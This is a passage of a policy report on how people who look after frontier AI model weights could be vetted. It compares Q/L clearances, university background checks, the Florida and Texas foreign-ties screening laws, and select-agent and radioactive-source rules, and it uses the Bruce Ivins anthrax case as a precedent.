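A Tier 5 investigation, which a Q clearance requires, cost $5,890 in fiscal year 2026, up from $5,355 the year before, according to the trade blog post *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*. The increase matches the 10 per cent rise that the National Institutes of Health reported to its staff in *For Administrators*. Priority service raised the 2026 price to $6,361. DCSA has kept its prices for initial investigations unchanged for 2027, so $5,890 should still be the standard price.

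With adjudication included, defence agencies paid $668 for a Tier 3 investigation in 2025, compared with $5,674 for a Tier 5. Most of the difference presumably pays for investigators to interview people. Enrolment in continuous vetting, the record checks that continue after a clearance is granted, costs $91.80 a year according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*.

At these prices, Tier 5 investigations for the example centre's 24 administrators and six security and key-custody staff would cost $176,700, which is small compared with the cost of the computers. The centre might not have to pay this, because the department does not normally charge its contractors for investigations. Cost is therefore not the main obstacle to weights custodians getting a Q clearance.

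The wait for a clearance is a bigger problem. The department's order sets no time limit for an ordinary investigation and refers to national targets instead. Federal averages for Top Secret cases were around eight months in 2024 and 2025, and Secret cases were quicker. These figures may well have changed, so a facility should ask its personnel security office for current ones. At eight months, a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract would spend two-thirds of it waiting, and a summer student would leave before the investigation ended.

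About four million people across the government and its contractors were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s. The department's order and its published answers to applicants do not give a separate count for Q and L clearances.

### Why commercial weights do not qualify

The request form asks what classified information or nuclear material the person will use, and there is nothing to enter for an administrator who looks after a commercial model on an unclassified machine. The model's value does not make it classified, even though it may be worth more to a foreign state than many Secret documents. The executive order on National Security Information lets the government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it, which normally excludes a company's own weights.

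Working at a national laboratory does not by itself qualify someone for a clearance. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California runs one of the department's main supercomputing centres for open science. Berkeley Lab's *Security Clearances* (2025) bars everyone from creating, opening or storing classified information on the site, and only a limited number of staff hold clearances. To get one, they need a government function with a need-to-know, an assignment to national security work, or a continuing need to join classified discussions. If a developer placed frontier weights on Berkeley's computers, that alone would not qualify the administrators for clearances.

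#### A classified contract

A university or company that takes on classified work for the department needs a facility clearance, which includes a check on whether foreigners own or control it. Its staff can then apply for personal clearances if the contract requires them to see classified matter.

This could help a university indirectly. Suppose three of the example centre's administrators already hold a Q for their work on a classified project. The centre could choose those three to look after the weights as well, and so benefit from the investigations done for that project. It could not invent a small classified project to clear all 24, because the department would ask what each of them needed to see. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, a contract that involves valuable government property can also lead to a facility clearance. That would not help here, because the weights belong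 to the developer and clearing an organisation does not clear its staff.

#### A classified computer

At Los Alamos, for example, people with access to the classified data on Venado need a clearance because of that data, and as a side effect, the people who look after OpenAI's weights there are cleared too. The order also lets a site manager request clearances for people who would otherwise come across secrets by accident, which could include technicians who work close to the machines.

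Requiring a Q or L clearance is the strongest of the existing options. It suits a weapons laboratory well, but it would defeat the purpose of most university projects, and a centre that wants to study a model openly cannot use it. Foreign students could not use the machine, American students would have to wait for a clearance, and nobody could take results away without a check for classified information.

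#### A sensitive position

From 22 August 2024, the Department of Energy (2024) extended Part 710 to people who hold or apply for a "sensitive position". This is a job, in or supporting a federal agency, whose holder could cause "a material adverse effect on the national security". The definition includes contractors and applies whether or not the person has access to classified information.

A custodian of frontier weights at a national laboratory fits that description rather well. The department would still have to designate the post as sensitive, and there is no public sign that it has done so for anyone who looks after model weights. If it did, the custodian could get a federal investigation and a decision under the same thirteen guidelines, even if the weights were unclassified. A university would have a weaker claim unless it held the weights for a government programme, such as the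 Genesis Mission. A laboratory that wants federal vetting for staff who handle an unclassified model should probably ask about a sensitive designation first.

#### A new law

Congress could create a category of protected model weights and authorise the government to vet the people who hold them, much as it did for nuclear material. This would cover universities and companies directly, without stretching rules written for other purposes. But lawmakers would have to decide which models to include, when to remove older ones, and whether to apply the citizenship rule used for Q and L clearances.

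In Britain, vetting does not always depend on access to classified documents. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a pre-employment check rather than a formal clearance, covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions. The Counter-Terrorist Check adds a search of Security Service records and can apply to people who need unescorted access to certain military, civil or commercial sites, even if they never see classified material. Security Check, for regular access to SECRET material, also covers finances and is roughly comparable to an L clearance. Developed Vetting, for regular access to TOP SECRET material, includes a long personal interview and inquiries with people who know the applicant, and is closer to a Q. British applicants also need a sponsor, but eligibility usually depends on how long they have lived in the country, and only some posts require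 citizenship. A rule that required vetting for access to the room where the weights are kept, as the Counter-Terrorist Check can, would suit a hosting facility better than the American rule.

### Who works at a laboratory without a clearance

At laboratories that do open science, most staff, students and users need no clearance. They still go through some checks, which depend on the badge they need, their nationality and whether they come to the site.

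Employees and long-term contractors usually need a federal identity card, which requires at least a Tier 1 investigation. This is a basic check, mostly of records, for which DCSA charges $197. The department refuses the card if it cannot verify the person's identity, reasonably suspects them of terrorism, or has good reason to expect that they will misuse the card, the computers or protected information. It may also refuse the card over dishonesty, crime, or drug or alcohol abuse.

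A foreign citizen who has lived in the United States for less than three years cannot have a Tier 1 investigation. The laboratory can issue a local badge instead, after an FBI fingerprint check, searches of FBI and terrorist-screening records, and a check of immigration status. The Department of Energy warns that these searches "provide limited results". They would reveal little about someone who had spent their entire adult life in another country.

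#### Extra rules for foreign citizens

The Department of Energy's March 2026 order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, adds a separate approval for foreign citizens. The laboratory must record what they will work on, where, why and for how long. Most foreign researchers submit a CV that covers every job since they turned 18 and leaves no gaps in the past ten years. Those from countries the department considers riskier fill in a longer questionnaire.

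The department's counterintelligence office also arranges searches of government records, called "indices checks". The results must come back before people from sensitive countries start most kinds of work, and the department advises laboratories to allow 45 days. The results are valid for two years. Approvals last up to two years for people from sensitive countries or for work on sensitive subjects, and up to four years otherwise. The department tightened the timing of some approvals in late 2025, according to Berkeley Lab (2026).

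Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran may not enter Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, except for areas open to the public. Only the Secretary of Energy or the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration can waive the ban, and they must certify to Congress that the visit is in the national interest.

The subject of the work can also trigger a review. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* requires a review before any non-citizen starts work involving export-controlled technology, a research area on the department's list of restricted technologies, or certain protected information, such as details of computer vulnerabilities. Whether model weights fall into any of these categories depends on the model and the current export rules, so a host should determine this before the weights arrive.

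#### Computer users

Some of the Department of Energy's supercomputers are "user facilities", which outside researchers can use under a standard agreement. The department relaxes two rules for these facilities at laboratories outside the weapons complex. Citizens of the countries it treats as highest risk do not need the extra review against the list of restricted technologies, although their indices checks must still be complete before they start work. People from other sensitive countries can start work before their checks are complete.

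The foreign access order does not cover American users. A graduate student who logs in remotely to an open-science machine may never need a federal badge, and the centre may know little more than the student's name, university and project. If the machine is unclassified, the clearance system would not stop the centre from letting that account read the weights.

Laboratories can partly close this gap under existing rules, without waiting for clearances. The Department of Energy's August 2026 order requires each site to design its own badge programme around the risk of each role and area. A laboratory could use it to require a completed Tier 1 investigation for everyone who enters the room where the weights are, and to keep people on local badges under escort. This would still be much weaker than a Q clearance, because investigators would not interview neighbours.

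## How universities screen employees, students and contractors

A university has no federal badge office, so it hires the people who run its supercomputers through its ordinary hiring process. After making an offer, the human resources office typically sends the candidate's details to a commercial vendor, which searches public records. Universities set up these checks mainly to keep violent or dishonest people away from students, patients and cash. The checks do this reasonably well, but few of them relate to espionage.

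### What the check contains

The basic background check at the University of Texas at Austin, home of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, costs $29, according to the university's *Background Check Process*. The vendor searches Texas police records, national criminal records, sex offender registers and government sanctions lists, and traces the candidate's Social Security number to confirm their identity. The basic package does not verify degrees or past jobs. Departments pay another $12 to confirm a degree and another $21 to confirm past jobs.

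Carnegie Mellon University, which runs the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center jointly with the University of Pittsburgh, confirms each new outside hire's highest degree and typically seven years of employment under its *Staff Background Check Policy* (2019). It checks driving records only for jobs that involve driving, and credit history only for finance posts and people who handle cash. A storage administrator who can copy every file on the machine therefore normally gets no credit check.

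These packages leave out most of what a clearance investigator spends time on, including relatives abroad, second salaries from foreign institutes, unpaid debts and interviews with neighbours. Linh Tran, the invented administrator with medical debts and a brother at a Vietnamese state company, would pass easily because the check covers neither subject. The check also works poorly for someone who has just arrived in the country, since a Social Security trace finds American addresses. Carnegie Mellon's policy allows international searches but does not require them.

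*Counterintelligence and Security* (2025), guidance from the Texas Department of Public Safety, lists twelve signs of an insider threat, including unexplained wealth, concealed foreign contacts, attempts to gain wider access and unauthorised use of removable drives. The basic $29 screening package checks directly for only one of them, a criminal history.

Few candidates fail background checks. The University of Illinois withdrew 25 job offers in 2018 after more than 13,000 checks, or about one in 520, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *25 job offers revoked after U of Illinois background checks* (2019). The checks could still be useful despite this low rate, because some people with relevant convictions probably never apply. Illinois also considers how old and how relevant a conviction is, and does not reject people automatically. The rate doesn't measure how many foreign agents applied, since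 the checks did not screen for them.

#### After the first check

Most employees who stay in the same job never have another background check. At Texas, a student employee's check lasts 60 months, long enough to cover most of a doctorate, if they stay enrolled and keep a job with the same requirements. The University of Texas System's *UTS 124 Criminal Background Checks* partly makes up for the lack of repeat checks by requiring employees to report any criminal charge, except for minor offences punishable only by a fine, within five business days, but this relies on employees being honest.

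Some policies, however, provide for further checks after the first. The University of California's *PPSM-21* (2025), its hiring policy for staff, lets departments repeat job-related checks as long as they treat people in similar jobs alike. UC Irvine's *Procedure 21.a Background Check* goes further by enrolling people, once they pass, in a service that tells the university about later arrests and driving incidents.

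### Who gets a check

The table compares written rules at five institutions that run large research computing centres. Besides Texas and Carnegie Mellon, they are the University of Illinois, which runs the National Center for Supercomputing Applications; the University of California, whose San Diego campus has a supercomputer centre; and the University of Florida, which runs HiPerGator. The Illinois column draws on the *U of I System Policy on Background Checks* (2015) and, for the main campus in Urbana, the *Campus Background Check Implementation Guidelines* (2024). The Florida column covers only the university's separate screening for foreign ties, set out in *Researcher and Research Support Screening*, not its ordinary criminal checks.

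| Group | Texas (Austin) | Illinois (Urbana) | California | Carnegie Mellon | Florida (foreign ties only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New staff | Yes | Yes | In "critical" posts | Yes | In research and research-support posts |
| New faculty | Yes, including unpaid | Yes | Outside the staff policy | Outside the staff policy | In research posts |
| Existing staff | If no check is on file, and on many job changes | On moving to a security-sensitive post | On moving to a critical post | If the law or their duties require it | On moving to a research post |
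| Graduate assistants | Yes | In security-sensitive posts | Student staff in critical posts | Outside the staff policy | Student temporary workers exempt |
| Unpaid students | Some, after a questionnaire | In security-sensitive roles | Outside the staff policy | Outside the staff policy | Not listed |
| Visitors | Some, after a questionnaire | Paid scholars; others in security-sensitive roles | Outside the staff policy | Outside the staff policy | International visitors, by a separate route |
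| Contractors | Some, after a questionnaire | In security-sensitive roles | If a department marks the service critical | Outside the staff policy | Not listed |

Several of these universities require extra checks for people who work with children. "Outside the staff policy" means only that this policy does not cover the group, though the university may check them under another rule.

Screening policies can easily miss long-serving administrators. Illinois introduced its current policy in 2015 and Carnegie Mellon in 2019, and both focus on people who are joining or changing jobs. An administrator who has held the same post at Illinois since 2008 may never have been checked under the policy, despite having more access than almost anyone hired later. Texas avoids this by requiring a check on any current employee who has none on file.

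In California, screening depends heavily on whether a post is classed as "critical". UC San Diego's *Background Checks* counts a post as critical if it has access to "cars, keys, cash, children, computers, and sensitive information", so the term surely covers anyone who administers a supercomputer. But UC Davis' *Background Checks* leaves the decision to the hiring department, which fills in a worksheet for each post. A hurried department could easily treat a student programmer as an ordinary assistant, even if the job includes write access to the code that serves a model.

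### Are graduate students and contractors unvetted?

Some universities vet graduate students and contractors, although people who work in research security sometimes claim that none do. Texas checks all student employees. The University of Houston treats every post as security-sensitive in its *Background Checks for Employees*, and the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Employee Background Check Policy* explicitly covers graduate research assistants. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Background Check Policy for Employees and Affiliates* covers independent contractors, unpaid interns and visiting scholars.

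Some universities do not routinely check graduate students. Florida State University's *New Appointment Requirements* call for a criminal check on graduate assistants only if their duties warrant one, and the University of Illinois exempts students, fellows, volunteers and contractors by default. Suppose a research centre of 400 people followed the Illinois default. It has 180 university employees hired since 2015 (administrators, security staff, technicians and researchers), 180 graduate students and 40 contractor engineers. The university would have checked the employees, but not the other 220 people unless someone had classed their roles as security-sensitive.

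A centre can use that exception to close the gap by asking human resources to class every role with access to the weights as security-sensitive, without changing the rules for the rest of the campus. There is precedent for giving one sensitive facility its own check, as Texas already buys a special $86.44 package for its Nuclear Engineering Teaching Laboratory.

Students who have no job at the university are much harder to screen. The Texas system requires each campus to have a policy on student background checks, but it mandates checks only for students on clinical placements or working with patients. A doctoral student on an outside scholarship may do the same work on the same machine as a paid assistant without being checked, because checks usually depend on whether a person is on the payroll and take little account of what that person can access.

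#### Contractors and their employers

Universities screen contractors mainly through their contracts. The University of Texas System requires each campus to review proposed contracts and decide whether to demand criminal checks, based partly on whether the work gives access to the university's computers or confidential information. The University of Colorado's *Background Check Policy* supplies a standard clause for all contracts with its system office.

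Equipment suppliers may already vet their own engineers. The Austin questionnaire asks whether a contractor's employer has a current, comparable check on file and whether the person has a federal clearance, presumably to avoid paying for the same work twice. Relying on an earlier check is sensible for someone who repairs air conditioning. But if an engineer has an administrator login to the machines that hold frontier weights, the centre should find out what the supplier's check covered and when it took place, because the supplier may have only searched for convictions five years ago.

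Research sponsors can also ask for extra checks. Carnegie Mellon allows them as a condition of certain sponsored projects, such as those that involve access to a sponsor's secure network. A developer could include a similar clause in a hosting agreement, which would cover the postdoctoral researchers whom Carnegie Mellon's standard policy leaves out.

### Getting an account

Many people who use an academic supercomputer do not work for the university that owns it. Centres usually allocate computing time by project. A professor applies, reviewers judge the science, and the professor then names the students and collaborators who will do the work. The centre typically relies on each user's home university to establish who they are, through a university login or email address, and adds a second login step such as a phone app. Practice varies, but at this stage centres mainly check that the person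 belongs to the project, and nobody normally checks their background.

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a supercomputer into four zones. All users can log in to the access zone. Only administrators can enter the zones that manage the machine and store its data, though users can still read and write their stored files through the file system. The draft requires a second login step for everyone. It suggests that centres that normally use federal identity cards let outside users log in with alternatives, because there are so many outside users.

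The draft lists 287 controls from NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It adds advice specific to supercomputers for 60 controls, including one from outside the baseline, but gives no such advice for the nine controls that deal with personnel. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) kept the moderate baseline in the final version, which also tailors 60 controls.

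The general personnel controls still apply. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*, which reproduces the current wording from the US government's cloud security programme, requires an organisation to screen people before they get access to a system. The organisation decides what to look for and when to screen again, so a centre could comply with a $29 criminal check or with something close to a clearance investigation. It must also set rules for outside suppliers and require them to report when an engineer with a login or badge leaves.

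The rule to screen people before they get access, read literally, also covers every outside user, and the draft does not explain how a centre with thousands of them should screen them. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* shows how a campus may apply the general rule. It repeats the requirement almost word for word and leaves rescreening to each unit's human resources policy. The NIST guidance is voluntary for universities unless a contract or grant makes it binding.

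### State laws on foreign ties

Florida and Texas have gone well beyond the ordinary university check. (Federal law adds separate checks for work with dangerous pathogens and radioactive sources.)

#### Florida

Florida Statutes' *Screening foreign researchers* (2025) requires state universities with research budgets of at least $10 million to screen foreign citizens without permanent residence who apply for research or research-support posts, including students and visiting researchers. The universities must also screen applicants who are American citizens or permanent residents if they have an affiliation with an institution in a "country of concern", or have worked or trained there for at least a year. The University of Central Florida's *Screening For Research* lists the countries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela.

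Applicants must list every job since they turned 18, along with their publications, research funding and outside activities. Foreign citizens must also provide their passport and visa application. A research integrity office then contacts every university the applicant attended and every employer from the past ten years. It looks for publications the applicant left out, searches sanctions lists, and submits the applicant's name to the FBI or any other federal agency "reasonably willing" to examine it. The university may not employ someone who fails to disclose a substantial job or publication, unless the head of department explains in writing why the omission does not matter.

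This screening addresses planted candidates much more directly than a criminal check does, because a false career is harder to maintain when someone calls each employer. It does not address money problems or anger at an employer, and it does not cover most Americans with no foreign history. The usefulness of the FBI step depends on what the bureau already knows and will tell a university.

The University of Florida counts "controlling access to sensitive data" as research support, so a key custodian or storage administrator could fall under the rule. However, a change to someone's job description does not trigger a screening, so an administrator hired to run ordinary storage could later take charge of a developer's weights without being screened. The university's process also leaves out student temporary workers, although the statute names graduate and undergraduate students. A Florida centre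 should find out which office, if any, screens them. The University of Central Florida's *Foreign Influence Screening Graduate Students* (2024) describes a process for screening prospective graduate students.

#### Texas

A similar Texas law, the Education Code's *Higher Education Research and Protection* (2025), took effect in September 2025. It requires a background check for ties to a foreign adversary that would prevent a person from keeping research data secure. The requirement covers foreign citizens without permanent residence and anyone with an affiliation in an adversary country or at least a year of work or training there. A university may waive the check for anyone with an active federal clearance.

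Texas requires universities to screen people before giving them access to research data "or other sensitive data", as well as before hiring them. The access requirement is the most useful part for a hosting facility because it could cover the unpaid students, visitors and outside users whom payroll-based checks miss. The law does not define sensitive data, but a centre would be unwise to assume that frontier weights fall outside it. Read literally, the rule might even apply to a German student in Ohio who logs in to a machine in Austin. The state's research security council will probably need to use its power to set out low-risk cases in which universities may skip the screening.

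Executive order GA-48, which Governor Greg Abbott issued in November 2024, also requires routine reviews of state employees and contractors who could compromise critical infrastructure. The reviews look at criminal history and continuing connections to a foreign adversary's government or politics, and they apply to American citizens as well. Texas DPS recommends repeating them at least every five years. DPS counts cybersecurity systems as critical infrastructure and defines them as measures that protect a computer or network from unauthorised use. At the example centre, the reviews would almost certainly cover the six security and key-custody staff, and probably the 24 administrators.

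Texas campuses have begun to apply the order. The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Texas Executive Order GA-48* extends the reviews to computing and cybersecurity jobs. Texas A&M University (2025) told its faculty senate that it would include the contractor requirement in all its contracts.

The rules for a university centre in Texas require some of the strongest screening of any campus in the country, including repeat checks. There is little evidence yet on whether this screening works. Florida ordered an audit of its own screening law by July 2025, but an audit may show only that universities filled in the forms, not whether they caught anyone.

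### Legal limits on deeper checks

Most universities buy background reports from outside vendors, so their checks fall under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. Despite its name, the act covers criminal and employment reports as well as credit reports. The employer must tell the candidate about the report and get their consent. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a chance to dispute it. The University of California allows at least five business days for a reply. Once the decision is final, the employer must send a second notice. A university can still check an administrator's debts or former employers under these rules, though the process takes slightly longer.

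State law can restrict screening before hiring. The University of California normally cannot consider a candidate's criminal history until it has made a conditional offer, and it must then judge whether a conviction bears on the particular job. Under the state's Information Practices Act, candidates can also usually see their references and who wrote them. A former supervisor who doubts a candidate's honesty may well leave those doubts out of a reference the candidate can read.

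Discrimination law matters most when a check covers foreign ties. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat people worse because of their national origin, and federal immigration law limits discrimination by citizenship status. There are exceptions for restrictions that a law or government contract requires. A university that decided on its own to deny everyone born in China access to a model would take a serious legal risk. The risk would be lower if it asked everyone in the same role about current foreign employment and funding, and judged the answers by the same criteria.

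Universities mostly cannot use lie detectors. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers, including Carnegie Mellon, from using them, with narrow exceptions. The Act does not apply to state bodies, but the University of California's own policy forbids compulsory polygraphs except for police candidates.

#### The argument over California's disclosure law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act places extra duties on employers when an outside agency prepares a report on a person's character or background. Khawam and Schnabel explain that the employer must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written authorisation and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign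 influence. He argued that an employer should not have to share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

The objection has some force. If an agency's report explains that a particular institute is a front for a foreign intelligence service, a real agent who reads it learns what gave them away, and the service can prepare the next candidate better. The report could also endanger a source inside the institute.

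Secret screening reports can harm innocent people. Many researchers share a name, and transliteration from Chinese or Persian makes it easier to attribute one person's publications or employer to another. Applicants who never see the report can't point out the mistake, and it may reappear when another university uses the same agency. Applicants for a Q clearance can learn the case against them and ask for a hearing. It seems reasonable to expect at least as much from a private vendor, whose sources are weaker.

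Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the federal government could keep the sensitive information and give the employer only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few defined AI roles. The first option would protect sources, but the person being vetted would still need a way to challenge a bad recommendation. For a university, the conflict may be smaller than Lyons suggests. Much of what Florida checks, such as degrees, past employers and current affiliations, comes from the applicant, so showing them the results reveals little.

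### Why universities keep checks light

Price is a weak explanation for not screening everyone. At Texas rates, the basic package plus degree and job checks costs $62 per person, or $24,800 for all 400 people at the example centre. The larger burden is the staff time needed to check a person's history abroad. If 50 foreign students arrived each year and each listed a total of four schools and employers, staff would have to contact 200 institutions, many of them in other languages and time zones.

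Delay is a better reason. UC Davis reports that its vendor completes more than 90 per cent of checks within two business days of receiving the candidate's details, but Florida State University says the timing of Florida's foreign-influence approvals can depend on when the trustees and the state's Board of Governors meet. A student with another offer may not wait, and a centre that replaces a quarter of its students each year must repeat the process every autumn.

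Universities also worry about their standing as open institutions. Illinois requires a review of its policy at least every three years, including its effect on academic quality, workforce diversity and international reputation. In Texas, the argument has been mostly about travel. *Stop politicizing international academia* (2025), an opinion column in Austin's student newspaper, The Daily Texan, objected that the state's ban on most work trips to six countries keeps faculty and student employees from conferences and fieldwork. Vetting people's opinions raises a related problem. Asking a custodian whether they think AI models should be public might help identify a future leaker, but at a state university it would probably bring a free-speech complaint.

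Screening poses the greatest risk to foreign students. Florida and Texas screen every foreign citizen without permanent residence, including those from allied countries, while an American colleague with the same access may face only a criminal check. Both states also require universities to give law enforcement the names of people they reject through this screening, so an applicant who forgot to list a substantial research post could end up with an FBI file.

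Security officials reply that the threat is real and that universities hold what foreign states want. Texas DPS warns that hostile governments aim to steal protected information and intellectual property, and target state bodies and their employees. Some officials also accept that checks are not enough on their own. In The Daily Texan's *Texas bill establishes higher education research security council for R1 research institutions* (2025), Kevin Gamache of the Texas A&M University System called research security a cultural issue as well as a compliance one, and asked for regular training suited to each role.

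The two sides disagree partly because they have different people in mind. The case against heavy checks is strong for the thousands of students who use a shared machine, but much weaker for the few dozen people who can copy a developer's weights. Khawam and Schnabel favour risk-based vetting that draws on arms-export rules, which consider a person's contacts with certain countries rather than nationality alone.

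A university that hosts weights may not be free to decide for itself who can use them. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest models, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A similar order covering a hosted model could immediately shut out a large part of a university research group, even if its members had passed vetting.

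## Federal vetting of university staff and students who handle dangerous materials

Some graduate students and technicians already need official approval before they can work with dangerous germs, strong radioactive sources or reactor fuel. The rules for vetting them do not cover model weights, but they are the closest precedent for a university that hosts weights, because they mostly do not require security clearances and do not exclude all foreign citizens.

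The Federal Select Agent Program covers germs and toxins. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites, covers radioactive sources and research reactors.

| | Germs and toxins | Large radioactive sources | Research reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | FBI, and the university for the most dangerous agents | The university, with an FBI fingerprint check | FBI, from fingerprints |
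| Who decides | The federal programme, and the university for the most dangerous agents | A reviewing official at the university | A reviewing official whom the NRC has approved |
| Are employers and references contacted? | Only if the university chooses | Yes | Not under the fingerprint rule |
| Repeat check | Every three years | Every ten years, fingerprints only | No interval in the fingerprint rule |

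### Germs and toxins

A select agent is a germ or toxin that could severely threaten public health, animals or crops, such as anthrax, Ebola virus or ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture regulate the laboratories that hold these agents. *Select Agents and Toxins*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), bars a laboratory from giving anyone access until one of the two agencies has approved that person. The rules count the ability to get hold of an agent as access, so a technician with a key to a freezer that holds select agents needs approval even if the job never involves opening it.

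The FBI's part of the vetting is a security risk assessment. New applicants send a form and two fingerprint cards to its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, according to the FBI's instructions, and the group searches criminal, immigration, national security and other government databases. Unlike a Q clearance investigation, the assessment does not include interviews with former colleagues.

Federal law bars "restricted persons" outright. They include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people in the country illegally, and anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. They also include anyone who has been committed to a mental institution, and citizens of countries on the State Department's terrorism list unless they are permanent residents of the United States. That list includes Iran and North Korea but not China or Russia.

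According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, the search also covers people whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power. The government may refuse these people even if they have no convictions. Suspicion of this kind is the most useful ground for protecting model weights because it draws on intelligence that a university's background check vendor does not have.

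#### Who gets through

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. Academic institutions made up 36 per cent of the 230 registered organisations and accounted for 3,517 access approvals, more than any other type of organisation. That is about 42 approvals per academic institution, not far from the example centre's total of 30 administrators, security staff and key-custody staff.

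The programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about one refusal for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment, and an authority had ruled one mentally incompetent. Four people appealed that year and none succeeded. From 2015 to 2023, annual refusals ranged from 10 to 30.

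The annual report does not list any of the 18 as a suspected spy or terrorist. Such people may rarely apply, or a database search may rarely find them, and the figures cannot show which. In an early review, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI was managing the assessments effectively. It praised the bureau for setting processing goals, correcting weaknesses quickly and giving people a way to appeal. These findings suggest that the programme was well run, but they do not show how many dangerous applicants it catches.

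The assessment itself probably costs a university little. The university spends more on the other requirements, which include a Responsible Official who must be physically present at the site, yearly training and drills, and approved staff to escort any cleaner or repair worker who could reach an agent.

#### Extra checks for the most dangerous agents

The FBI's search establishes whether there is a legal reason to refuse someone. Since 2012, universities have also had to judge whether people who work with "Tier 1" agents should be trusted. These agents, such as anthrax, Ebola and plague, could cause the most harm if misused. The Department of Health and Human Services introduced this requirement under an executive order, in a rule titled *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). In 2024, 119 organisations held Tier 1 registrations.

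A university with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterwards. Its staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that could affect safety or security. The regulations do not specify what the first assessment must include, so one campus could question former supervisors while another does little more than confirm a degree.

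Smallpox has the strictest rule. Anyone with independent, unescorted access to the virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

### Bruce Ivins

The strongest argument for suitability checks is the case of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating another scientist, whom the government later cleared, before it concluded that Ivins was responsible. He killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him.

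No court tested the case against Ivins. In 2011, a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from.

A panel of behavioural experts led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff reviewed Ivins's mental health records with a federal court's permission. Its 2010 report supported the FBI's conclusion. The panel found that Ivins already had a long history of serious disturbance, including criminal behaviour and the sabotage of another researcher's work, when the institute hired him in 1980. This history would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance, but nobody followed up the medical records where officials could have found it.

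The FBI's risk assessments would probably not have stopped Ivins either. They began in 2003, after the attacks, and he kept working with anthrax for several more years. He had no serious conviction, and seeing a psychiatrist does not make someone a restricted person.

#### Records of conduct and tests of character

Even after the Ivins case, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory body, recommended in 2009 against using mental assessments, drug and alcohol tests or lie detectors to judge reliability. Berger, Roderick and colleagues (2014), in *Bridging Science and Security for Biological Research*, quote the board's view that identifying malevolent intent "appears, if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". They add that few employees ever pose a threat, so screening for risk factors would wrongly flag many harmless people. Some good scientists might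 also refuse to give an employer their medical history.

The Saathoff panel and the advisory board do not really contradict each other. The panel faulted officials for not following up records of what Ivins had done. The board doubted that a test could reveal hidden intentions, but it saw value in looking at someone's past work and performance. To follow both, a centre that hosts weights should ask former employers about threats, sabotage or broken security rules, and act on the answers.

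Berger and colleagues report that former employers and referees often say little about applicants, especially those who are not US citizens, because they fear legal liability. They also describe administrators who had no authoritative guidance on what to look for. Several institutions responded by forming teams from their human resources, legal, police, safety and health offices to judge Tier 1 staff.

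Their report warns that these programmes are expensive and damage staff trust, and that the traits that worry a security officer may be the ones that make a scientist creative. A careless programme could even turn a loyal scientist into a security risk. The report summarises a 2013 meeting of university officials, scientists and security experts, which the FBI paid for, and does not measure the programmes' cost or success. But its warnings are plausible, and they come from people who had to run the checks.

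### Large radioactive sources

Some universities and hospitals use strong radioactive sources to irradiate blood and treat patients. Part 37 of the NRC's regulations applies to sites with large enough amounts of any of 16 radioactive materials. It covers about 960 licence holders, including many companies.

The university does most of the investigating. eCFR's *Background Investigations and Access Authorization Program* requires it to look back over seven years, or to the person's eighteenth birthday if that is more recent. The main steps for someone who needs unescorted access are:

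1. The person signs a consent form and discloses their personal history.
2. The university checks identity documents and sends fingerprints to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI.
3. The university contacts every employer from the past seven years and confirms the education the person claims.
4. It speaks to referees, who normally cannot be close relatives or members of the same household, and tries to find others whom the person did not name.
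5. A reviewing official considers all the information, decides whether the person is "trustworthy and reliable", and records the reasons.

If an employer or school has not replied after at least ten business days, the university must record this and try another source. The independent references in step 4 are particularly useful for vetting people who will have access to model weights, because a foreign intelligence service can prepare three friendly referees much more easily than everyone who has worked with the candidate.

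The reviewing official must pass the same kind of investigation and cannot appoint other reviewing officials. The rules also protect applicants. A university may not refuse someone solely because of a charge that a court dismissed, or an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome. It may not use criminal records to discriminate by national origin. Before a final refusal, it must let the person correct or explain the information, and it must review the decision if the person asks.

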